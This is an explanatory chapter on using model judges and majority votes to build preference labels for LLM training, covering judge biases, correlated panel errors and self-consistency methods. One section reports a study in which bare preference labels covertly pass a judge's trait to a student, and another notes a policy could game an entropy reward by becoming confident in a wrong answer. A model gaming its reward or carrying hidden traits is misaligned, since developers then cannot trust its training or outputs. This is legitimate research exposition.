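Here *w*_j is the weight of item *j*, and *c*_j is 1 if the answer meets that item and 0 if not. For example, a checklist for summarizing a post about losing a job might have three items: the summary mentions the job loss (weight 3), it states what the author is asking (weight 2), and it is under 50 words (weight 1). A summary that meets the first and third items scores 4/6, or 0.67, and one that meets the first and second scores 5/6, or 0.83. If the developer wants pairs, the second summary becomes the chosen answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Rubrics as Rewards*,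 along with a variant in which the judge reads the whole checklist and gives a single score. On medical questions, their best version beat a rating without a checklist.

Rubrics also appear in ordinary preference labelling in 2026. The safety prompt that Liu and colleagues used for LLM-jp-4 defines each score from 1 to 5. An answer that is safe but not useful gets a 3, and a single violation anywhere in an answer should lower its score to 1 or 2.

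A checklist replaces one vague question with several narrow ones, and a judge is more likely to answer "is it under 50 words?" correctly than "is it good?". A checklist can't help with qualities that nobody thought to list. For the arithmetic question in the running example, the most important item is whether the final answer is correct, and a judge that can't solve the problem may not be able to check that reliably.

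## Systematic errors of model judges

Lee and colleagues' results with their smallest judge suggest that training can tolerate many random errors in the labels. Errors that share a pattern are worse, because the policy can learn the pattern. If a judge favours long answers regardless of quality, training on its labels produces a policy that writes long answers.

### Position bias

Researchers measure position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which swapping the answers changes the verdict. Another measure is the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that go to the first position. Each answer appears first once, so an unbiased judge scores 0 on this measure, while a judge that always picks the same position scores 0.5.

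*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench in March and April 2026. Position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which must have picked one of the two positions about 69% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, but other recent models were more biased, including GPT-5.4 at 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 at 0.094. The team switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so these judges may behave differently in normal use.

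Asking a biased judge the same question again doesn't expose its bias. Qwen 3 8B, the most biased of the 21 judges, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1.

A judge can also have large order effects that average to near zero, for example if it favours the first answer on half the questions and the second on the rest. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study of two older judges, the first answer won on 17 of 29 questions with GPT-4.1-mini, which is close to even. But the study found a significant order effect on 24 of the 29 questions when each was considered separately.

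The bias of a single model also changes with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias score of 0.041 on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, and found that its verdict depended on the order of the summaries in 908 pairs. It chose the second position both times in 794 of those pairs and the first position both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs, split 68 to 38. GPT-4o-mini also strongly favoured the second position on SummEval, but it favoured the first in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, where the first position won 21 of 29 questions. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's bias on one task and use that figure to correct its verdicts on others.

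Order matters most when the judge can hardly tell the answers apart, according to the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). This fits the flip rates that Norman and colleagues measured for 16 judges. The median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder pairs of JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench, perhaps because they could usually tell which answer was correct.

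Telling a judge to ignore the order of the answers doesn't eliminate position bias. All nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) favoured the first answer despite such an instruction. The usual remedy is to average the verdicts from both orders, which doubles the number of calls. It also leaves some pairs without a useful label, since two equally strong and opposite verdicts average to 0.5. A developer who can make only one call per pair should at least randomise the order, which turns most of the bias into noise. If the newer policy's answer always came first, the bias would systematically help or hurt that policy.

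Judges can show position bias even when they score each answer separately, if the prompt lists descriptions of the possible scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shows that judges tend to prefer score options at particular places in the list. Averaging over a few random orders of the options reduced this bias for most models, but agreement with human ratings improved mainly for those with a strong bias.

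### Length and style

A judge has a length bias if it prefers longer answers regardless of what the extra words add. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and GPT-4o-mini had the highest value. They contrast this with work from 2023 that attributed 20% to 40% of the variance to length and style.

This is good news, but the measure can't separate bias from quality. If the longer answers in a collection are better on average, an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation, and a correlation near zero could mean a slight bias against length. The team also used only one prompt and warns against concluding that the problem has gone away.

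An older experiment shows that training on the labels of a judge that prefers style can make answers more attractive but less often correct. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used gpt-3.5-turbo to label answers to Chinese and English prompts. The judge gave higher scores to detailed, well-presented answers and often missed mistakes. Its labels matched those of human checkers on 78% of pairs for open questions, but on only 56% for maths and 48% for multiple-choice questions. After training on these labels, the policy won more comparisons judged by human evaluators, but the share of its answers that they found satisfactory fell by 4.6 percentage points.

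To correct this, the team had the judge check each final answer against a standard answer before comparing anything else. Label accuracy rose to 80% for maths and 82% for multiple choice, and training now raised the satisfaction rate by 2.1 points. Developers can't use this method without an answer key.

The RM-Bench scores of the 2025 reasoning judges suggest that later judges are better at ignoring style, but it still influences them. A limit on the length ratio, like the one in the LLM-jp-4 recipe, removes the largest differences in length but not differences in formatting or confidence of tone.

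Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, trained the judge to ignore such features. They changed the order, length or formatting of answers without changing the meaning, then used DPO to favour judgements unaffected by the change over judgements affected by it. This training can only cover features its designers thought of, and the language an answer is written in is easy to miss. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites several studies in which judges gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data.

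### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, or answers like them, beyond what their quality warrants. A strong model's answers often are better, so counting how often a judge votes for itself doesn't measure self-preference. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using tasks with checkable answers: maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders.

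Models that were better at solving the problems chose their own answers more often when judging, and those choices were mostly correct. On maths pairs with one right and one wrong answer, Qwen2.5-72B was correct in 96.6% of the cases where it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one in the pair. Suppose its answer is right in 96 of 100 such pairs and wrong in 4. If the model, acting as judge, picks its own answer in all 96 cases and in 86% of the other 4, then 96.5% of those choices are correct. The 86% matters more for training because developers most need good labels on the questions a model gets wrong.

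*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that such a figure may not show self-preference. If a judge answered a question wrongly, the question is probably hard for it, and it might prefer another model's wrong answer just as often. The paper therefore compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answers with how often it votes for a similarly capable model's wrong answers to the same questions, and counts only the excess as self-preference. A judge that preferred both kinds of wrong answer 86% of the time would have no self-preference by this definition, though its labels would be just as bad.

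Newer studies disagree about whether self-preference persists when the source is hidden from the judge. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of generated text, so that writing style couldn't affect the result. With the source hidden, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as someone else's lowered it, regardless of who had made it.

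*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied written answers to medical questions and found self-preference in every judge. It compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the ranks outside judges gave that answer. Hiding the models' names did not remedy the bias, which was about 8% smaller when the names were shown. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken it either.

These results are compatible if the bias comes mainly from the text, because a judge can find its own wording and habits in a medical answer but not in a bare selection. However, the medical result may not be entirely due to bias, since a judge that knew more than the outside judges would be right to rank its own answer higher than they did.

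One proposed explanation for self-preference is familiarity. *Fairness or Fluency?* describes evidence that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text to which they assign a high probability, and a model's own answers usually have low perplexity. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this explanation by comparing outputs with similar perplexity. It measured bias with a ratio that exceeds 1 when judges give undeserved credit to their own outputs more often than to others'. Among the most familiar outputs, the ratio was 1.03 for health answers, or almost no bias, but 1.48 for code. For code that the judges recognised as their own, it was 1.88. Familiarity may therefore explain much of the bias in some tasks, but not in all.

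Chen and colleagues found that judges preferred their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. A developer can also avoid this bias by having the judge compare two answers written by another model. If the judge's own model wrote both answers, as in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, authorship doesn't favor either one, but the judge may still prefer the one that is more familiar to it.

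### Preference leakage between related models

A judge may also favour an answer because the model that wrote it is related to the judge. The two may share a developer, for example, or one may have been trained on the other's outputs. This bias is called preference leakage.

Researchers measure a judge's preference for its own model family by comparing how related and unrelated judges rate the same answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) does this with judges and answers from several model families. No judge scores its own outputs, so any remaining preference is for the family. The paper also reviews earlier studies that found such a preference, including one in which judges favoured models that behaved like them.

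The size of the effect is less certain than for self-preference, because a family's answers may be better. The family figures in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* don't resolve this uncertainty, because they include the model that wrote the answer, and the other models in its family may not share its preference.

Leakage could enter preference labels even in a recipe like LLM-jp-4's, where the student first learned from the judge's answers and then wrote both answers in each pair. Random sampling makes some of the student's answers closer to the judge's style than others. If the judge prefers those answers, its labels train the student to imitate that style more closely.

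A developer can reduce the risk by choosing a judge from an unrelated model family and a final evaluator from a third family. An evaluator related to the judge may reward habits that the model learned from the judge's labels. However, tests of judge panels show that even unrelated models make many of the same mistakes.

### Scores that contradict comparisons, and cycles

A judge's scores can contradict its comparisons, and its comparisons can form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured both problems on answers to questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, a set of difficult requests from real users. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the scores and the comparison conflicted on 23.3% of pairs, including cases where only one of the two gave a tie.

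In comparisons alone, the judge contradicted itself in 15.2% of the small sets of answers tested. Few of these contradictions were true cycles. In most, the judge called A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C.

Part of this comes from a standard remedy for position bias, which the baseline used. It calls a pair a tie if swapping the order changes the verdict. Suppose A is slightly better than B, and B is slightly better than C. The verdict may flip on both close pairs, making them ties, but not on A against C, where the difference is larger. That counts as a contradiction, even though the judge's underlying ranking is consistent.

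A reward model learns nothing from a true cycle, in which the judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Bradley-Terry scores can't reproduce a cycle, so the model's loss on the three labels is lowest when it scores all three answers equally.

To reduce these inconsistencies, TrustJudge uses mean scores on a finer scale and combines the verdict probabilities from both answer orders before picking a winner. It can also break ties by perplexity. The conflict rate for Llama-3.1-70B fell to 14.9%, and the rate of contradictory sets fell to 4.4%. The method also improved accuracy, raising the share of exactly correct comparisons by 1.2 to 6.9 percentage points across judges of different sizes.

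The problem persists in newer tests. In a benchmark from Yang and colleagues, scores and comparisons agreed only 46% to 61% of the time for eight existing judges. DeepSeek-V3 reached 53%. The team trained its own 8-billion-parameter judge with a reward for giving the same verdict in both formats. It reached 65.5%, so the two formats still disagreed on about a third of cases. These figures aren't comparable with those from TrustJudge, because the data and definitions differ.

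### Problems the judge cannot solve

JudgeBench tests whether a judge can pick the objectively correct answer from a pair. It has 350 pairs covering areas such as maths and coding. Norman and colleagues ran all 21 judges on it, and this table compares some of the results, in percent, with the same judges' agreement with human preferences:

| Judge | Released | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
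| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9 | 96.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8 | 95.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 85.1 | 92.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 83.3 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6 | 81.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 84.5 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 84.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 81.0 | 64.5 |

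The judges agree with human preferences at almost the same rate, but their accuracy at identifying correct answers ranges from well above chance to nearly perfect. Llama 3.3 70B has one of the better MT-Bench scores and one of the worst JudgeBench scores, so a developer who chose a judge by its agreement with people could end up with one that is relatively poor at recognising correct solutions.

The MT-Bench column also leaves out every pair that people had called a tie. Norman and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48. Most of the gap probably comes from the ties, which kappa includes and the 85% does not. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but if chance agreement is one third, as they estimate, a kappa of 0.48 implies that the judge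 matches people on only about 65% of the pairs.

The best judges of early 2026 scored close to the maximum on JudgeBench, even without their built-in reasoning. This doesn't mean that judging correctness is a solved problem, because the pairs are difficult for a model like GPT-4o, but the strongest newer models can probably solve most of the problems themselves. Replacing the benchmark isn't simple. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, because models such as GPT-4o and Claude helped produce some of its correct labels. Testing judges against those labels would partly measure their agreement with other models.

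Models that are better at solving problems also tend to be better at judging answers. Chen and colleagues measured how often each of their eleven judges solved problems and how often it picked the right answer from a pair. The correlation between the two rates was 0.80 for maths, 0.71 for knowledge questions and 0.90 for code. This compares whole models, so it doesn't by itself show that a judge fails on the particular problems it can't solve. The 86% figure for Qwen2.5-72B is better evidence of that, because it covers only maths problems that the judge had answered wrongly. On those pairs, its labels were right at most 14% of the time, far worse than guessing.

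A likely reason is that judges often check an answer by solving the problem themselves, explicitly or implicitly. If a judge's own attempt at the running example ends in 40, it will tend to mark an answer of 40 as right and an answer of 42 as wrong, so its error in solving the problem produces a wrong label. Li and colleagues give a further reason, which is that their judge, gpt-3.5-turbo, struggled to follow all the steps they wanted it to take. It was meant to solve the problem, evaluate both answers and only then give scores.

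Some answers are easier to check than to find. A judge that can't solve an equation may still be able to check a proposed solution by substituting it. This may partly explain why Nie and colleagues found that checking improves faster than answering as models get better. Essay-like arguments and long proofs offer fewer such shortcuts.

For a small model, the obvious remedy is to use a judge that can solve the problems. The developer of the strongest model has no such judge, and neither does anyone whose questions nobody has answered.

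### Why a panel of judges helps less than its size suggests

A developer without one excellent judge might take a vote among several decent ones. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

$$0.8^3+3\times 0.8^2\times 0.2=0.512+0.384=0.896$$

The vote is therefore right 89.6% of the time, and more judges would raise that figure towards 100%. But the calculation assumes that judges err independently, and real judges tend to make the same mistakes.

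Kohli measured this with nine judges from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 would mean identical mistakes. A formula from survey statistics turns this into an effective number of independent votes:

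$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.2$$

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation. As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/φ̄, so even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, and the models may share a reading that most people don't. The result on 1,000 answer pairs from RewardBench is more relevant to preference labels. The error correlation there was 0.44, which makes the nine judges about as informative as two independent ones. The majority vote was right on 92.7% of pairs, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge and about 99.5% expected from a majority of nine independent judges with the same error rates. A developer without gold labels wouldn't know which judge was best, so a panel still offers some protection against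 choosing a bad one.

Correlated errors reduce the gain from a majority vote. Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of pairs. If they vote independently, the majority is right on 89.6% of pairs. If they act as one judge on 40% of pairs and vote independently on the rest, the correlation between their errors is 0.4, and the majority is right on 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.896, or 85.8% of pairs. The gain over a single judge then falls from 9.6 points to 5.8.

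Correlated errors reduce the accuracy of unanimous votes even more. A unanimous verdict from these three judges would be right 98.5% of the time if their errors were independent, but it is right only 88.1% of the time in the correlated case. Kohli saw the same effect in practice on the sentence task, where all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent errors would predict about 0.02%. A developer who keeps only unanimous labels therefore keeps the mistakes that all the judges share.

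Mixing model families reduces shared errors only slightly. On the sentence task, judges from the same family had an average error correlation only 0.05 higher than judges from different families, and on RewardBench the difference was 0.11. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation on the sentence task from 0.39 to 0.46. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or estimating the judges' error patterns from their votes, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

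*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat less overlap among ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models therefore adds some independence, but far less than the number of votes implies. In Kohli's data, five judges gave 90% as many effective votes as nine.

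### Traits that pass through bare labels

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preference labels, which seem too simple to carry more than a judgement about two answers, can also pass on an unrelated trait of the judge.

They used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, one as the student and one as the judge. The student received prompts asking it to continue a list of numbers and wrote five continuations for each. The judge then computed the probability of every continuation twice, once with a neutral instruction and once with an instruction saying that it loved a certain animal, such as cats. Each continuation *c* received the score:

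$$\Delta s(c)=\log p(c\mid\text{loves cats})-\log p(c\mid\text{neutral})$$

The highest-scoring continuation became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected answer. Both were plain lists of numbers from a student with no instruction about animals. The team used DPO to train one copy of the student on these pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. They then asked both models to choose a favourite animal from five options, using 50 versions of the question.

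The model with normal labels gave cats a higher probability than the model with swapped labels did on 82% of the questions, compared with 96% for lions and 52% for pandas, where 50% would mean no effect. The average gap between the two models was 13.3 for cats, 13.2 for lions and 1.4 for pandas, apparently in percentage points. The labels therefore shifted the preferences for cats and lions, even though the data never mentioned an animal.

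A second round of training on fresh labels weakened the effect with DPO. It strengthened the effect with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the student to imitate the chosen answers, but the effect there had started much smaller.

Picking a best and a worst from five continuations allows 20 outcomes, so each pair can carry up to about 4.3 bits, not the single bit the paper describes. The 50 questions are variations on one question put to the same trained models, so the results amount to a few training runs, not 50 independent tests.

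The effect did not appear reliably in a further experiment with a more ordinary judge, which saw two continuations and named the one that better matched its "inner preferences". The team averaged its verdict probabilities over both orders of the continuations. When the bias came only from the judge's instruction, the model trained on normal labels favoured the target animal more than the model trained on swapped labels did on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, so the shift went the wrong way. When the judge had also been trained to love the animal, the figures were 2%, 84% and 62%.

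Inspecting the answers would not reveal such a signal, since they contain nothing about animals. Using a judge and a student from different model families might weaken the signal, because similar effects in earlier work were stronger when both models had the same architecture, but the team did not test this for preference labels. The risk also depends on how the developer computes the labels. The score that worked here is the log of a ratio between two probabilities for the same text, the same form as the reward in DPO. Labels based on such ratios seem more exposed to hidden traits than labels based on a judge's stated verdict.

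## Ranking answers by how often the model reaches them

When a program can read the final answer from each sample, a developer can count how many samples reach each answer instead of using a judge. Counting needs no model calls beyond the sampling, and position, length and style don't affect the result. But all the samples come from one model, so a mistake that the model makes often also gets a high count.

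### From vote counts to preference pairs

In 2024 Prasad and colleagues turned vote counts into preference pairs with a method called Self-Consistency Preference Optimization, or ScPO. For each question, it works like this:

1. The current model writes *k* answers, each with its reasoning. For maths problems, *k* was 8.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each sample. The vote count *V*(*y*) of a sample is the number of samples with the same final answer.
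3. If the most frequent final answer has fewer than τ votes, the question drops out.
4. A sample with the most votes becomes the chosen answer, and a sample with the fewest becomes the rejected one. If several samples share a final answer, a random draw picks one of them.
5. The pair gets a weight, which is the difference in votes divided by *k*:

$$w(x)=\frac{V(y^+)-V(y^-)}{k}$$

In the running example, 42 has five votes, 40 has two and 36 has one. If τ is four votes, or half of *k*, the question stays. One of the five samples ending in 42 becomes the chosen answer, and the sample ending in 36 becomes the rejected one. The weight is (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5.

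The label is right if the correct answer is 42. If the correct answer is 36, the label is inverted, and training pushes the model away from the only correct sample. If the correct answer is 40, or a number that no sample reached, both answers in the pair are wrong. The procedure doesn't check the reasoning either, so the chosen sample may have reached 42 through two errors that cancel out.

The weight multiplies both parts of the training loss:

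$$\mathcal{L}=-w(x)\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)-\frac{\alpha\,w(x)}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

The first part is the DPO loss. The second part directly raises the probability of the chosen answer, divided by its length |*y*⁺| in tokens, and α sets the weight of this part. Under DPO alone, both answers can lose probability while their ratio improves, and the second part counteracts this.

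A weight of 0.5 halves each update, but the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens. A close vote therefore slows training without limiting the gap, whereas a soft label sets a target for it.

When all eight samples agree, there is no second answer to reject, so the question provides no training signal. This happens more often as training makes the model more consistent, which is why Prasad and colleagues drew extra samples at a high temperature.

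They also had a model write new problems, using four existing ones as examples. The new problems need no answer key because the vote supplies the label, and the threshold should remove most of those that make no sense. They mattered on MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, where only about 600 of the 6,700 training problems produced a usable pair in the first round and the new ones added 1,200.

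### What the pairs achieved

The starting model was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, before any instruction training. This table shows its accuracy when it writes a single answer, always taking the most likely token, in percent:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 14.5 |
| Imitating majority answers, two rounds | 56.7 | 17.0 |
| ScPO, one round | 61.0 | 17.4 |
| ScPO, two rounds | 63.9 | 19.7 |
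| Pairs from gold labels, two rounds | 64.3 | 20.3 |
| Gold labels plus voted pairs, two rounds | 66.6 | 20.5 |

Voted labels came within a point of gold labels on both sets and beat pairs picked by an off-the-shelf reward model. A third round added less than half a point.

The imitation row shows a model also trained using votes, but only to copy answers that agree with the majority. The comparison suggests that much of the benefit comes from the rejected answers. Kulkarni (2025), in *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models*, found a larger difference on another task, in which a 3-billion-parameter model chose values such as "striped" from a list to describe product photos. After a little training on labelled examples, its accuracy was 75.1%. DPO on voted pairs raised this to 85.7%, while imitating the majority answers lowered it to 66.5%. Adding more unlabelled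 products improved accuracy with DPO and reduced it with imitation. Kulkarni's explanation is that a small model's samples resemble one another, so copying them reinforces its early mistakes.

ScPO also improved results on ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles that each require filling in a whole table. In the first round, a puzzle was kept if at least two of 16 sampled answers were identical. An instruction-trained Llama 3 8B went from solving 11.6% of the puzzles to 18.1%, slightly more than the 17.2% solved by the 70-billion-parameter version. Most of the gain came from easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%, while accuracy on hard ones rose from 0.4% to 2.5%.

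These results are from 2024, on small models with plenty of room to improve. Prasad and colleagues repeated the maths experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and saw the same pattern. On MATH, training on voted labels scored slightly higher than training on gold labels, at 23.2% against 22.9%. Gold labels don't set a strict upper limit, because a question with no correct sample gives no gold pair.

### How many votes to require

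A higher threshold should give more accurate labels but fewer of them. Prasad and colleagues measured both effects on MATH, using the answer key to check the pairs. The starting accuracy was 14.5%, and each model had one round of training:

| Votes required | Accuracy margin | Pairs | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 6,700 | 15.4% |
| 30% | 44% | 2,400 | 16.3% |
| 50% | 57% | 1,800 | 17.4% |
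| 70% | 68% | 700 | 14.8% |

The accuracy margin is the accuracy of the chosen answers minus that of the rejected ones. It equals the share of pairs labeled correctly minus the share with inverted labels, so at least 57% of the pairs were labeled correctly at a threshold of half the votes. The rest, at most 43%, must have been mostly pairs of two wrong answers, with some inverted pairs. Even the strictest filter left up to 32% of the pairs without a useful label.

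The best result came with a threshold of half the votes. Stricter filtering improved the labels further, but 700 pairs were probably too few to train on. With 5,000 test problems, a one-point difference in accuracy is only slightly larger than sampling error, so the order of neighbouring rows is less certain than the overall pattern.

Kulkarni tested four thresholds on the product photos and also found that half the votes worked best, at 85.7%, compared with 83.0% for a threshold of 30% and 82.5% for 80%. Since two studies on such different tasks agree, half the votes is a reasonable default. However, both studies used correct answers to find it, and the best threshold presumably depends on how many unlabelled questions are available. With ten times as many, a developer could use a stricter threshold.

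Weighting the pairs by their vote margin raised the two-round model's score from 62.6% to 63.9% on GSM8K and from 18.7% to 19.7% on MATH. With a vote among eight answers at test time, however, the unweighted version scored higher on MATH, 25.6% to 24.6%.

The number of samples matters more. Prasad and colleagues used Somers' *D* to measure how well votes tracked correctness. This rank correlation is 1 when answers with more votes are always more accurate and 0 when votes and accuracy are unrelated. On GSM8K it was 0.39 with two samples, 0.65 with four, 0.80 with eight and 0.89 with sixteen. Two samples can only agree or split one to one, so they rarely separate answers. On MATH, where the model was much less accurate, the correlation with eight samples was lower, at 0.68.

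### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Reinforcement learning can use the most frequent answer without forming preference pairs. In *TTRL*, the policy samples 64 answers to a question, and the most frequent final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Training then uses a random 32 of those answers, each with a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.

The training algorithm, GRPO, scores each answer by subtracting the average reward for all sampled answers to the same question from that answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards. In the running example the average is 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.48, so each answer ending in 42 gets a score of 0.77 and each of the other three gets −1.29. The update makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. The policy then samples new answers for another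 vote, so the pseudo-labels can change during training.

The table gives accuracy before and after training, in percent. AIME 2024 and AMC are maths competitions, MATH-500 is a subset of MATH, and GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
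| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The models trained on the test questions, without the answers, so these figures show how well they adapted to questions they had already seen. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks it hadn't trained on. On MATH-500, its learning curve came close to that of a copy trained with the true answers.

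The policy can also become more accurate than its own labels. On AMC, single answers from the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model were over 20 percentage points more accurate than 16-answer votes by the same model before training. The votes also become more accurate as the policy improves.

Some of the largest gains probably have causes other than better mathematical ability. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, a lower share than at any of the next three difficulty levels. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens under a limit of 3,072, so many of them may have hit the limit before stating a result. After training, it solved 71.2% of these problems, with an average of 624 tokens. Accuracy rose by 45 percentage points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest.

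A later test of majority-vote pseudo-labels by Wang and colleagues supports this reading. They started from the instruction-trained version of the same model, which already scored 73.2% on MATH-500, and the majority reward raised that score only to 77.9%. Across five small models, scores improved on most maths benchmarks, but some runs collapsed.

*TTRL* offers an explanation for how training can succeed even when the majority vote is usually wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was correct on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most didn't match the wrong majority answer used as the label, so they correctly received a reward of 0, which the paper calls a "lucky hit".

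The share of correct rewards makes the labels look better than they are. Suppose that, of 64 answers, 11 share the most frequent wrong answer, 3 are correct and 50 are scattered over other wrong answers. If the most frequent answer gets a reward of 1 and all others get 0, the rewards are correct for the 50 scattered answers, or 78%. But the 11 answers rewarded with 1 are wrong, and the 3 correct answers get 0. The rewards imply a preference in 583 pairs, and none of these preferences is right, because 33 rank a wrong answer above a correct one and 550 rank one wrong answer above another. The useful part of the training signal presumably comes from questions where the most frequent answer is correct.

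Several later methods try to use more of the information in the votes. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a majority reward discards everything except the winning answer. In the running example, 40 has twice as many votes as 36, but both get 0. According to *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), RESTRAIN replaces the single winner with weighted pseudo-labels and penalises answers with low confidence, and MM-UPT extends the majority reward to questions about images.

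### Text without a final answer

Two good summaries of a post will almost never match word for word, so each would get one vote. *Universal self-consistency*, described in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023), uses a language model instead of a program that counts matches. The developer puts all the sampled answers into one prompt and asks the model to select the most consistent one. If the question calls for a list of names, for example, the model may pick the list whose names appear most often in the other answers.

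Universal self-consistency gives a chosen answer but no rejected one, so making a pair takes another step. It is also a kind of listwise judging and may share a judge's weaknesses. In a test in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025), the model compared maths answers step by step, but with programs it gave a conclusion without doing so. Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, report that universal self-consistency also loses accuracy on questions with short answers. Their method instead compares learned numerical summaries of the answers, which adds at most 0.9% to generation time.

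Another option is to group answers that mean the same thing and count the groups. EMPO, the method in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), does this for reinforcement learning. It sorts the sampled answers into clusters by meaning and rewards an answer more if its cluster is more probable. Training then lowers the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over the clusters:

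$$H=-\sum_{j} p(c_j)\log p(c_j)$$

Here *p*(*c*_j) is the share of answers in cluster *j*. If each final answer in the running example forms a cluster, the shares are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and the entropy is 1.30 bits. The entropy would be zero if all eight answers agreed, whether or not they were correct. According to the paper, a model could exploit this by becoming confident in a frequent but wrong cluster.

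Clusters treat all their members as equally good. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, wanted a ranking within the group. They sample 64 answers and use a small embedding model to turn each into a vector that represents its meaning. A clustering step keeps only the largest group of similar answers, which removes answers that wander off the topic. Each remaining answer then gets a score based on its similarity to the others:

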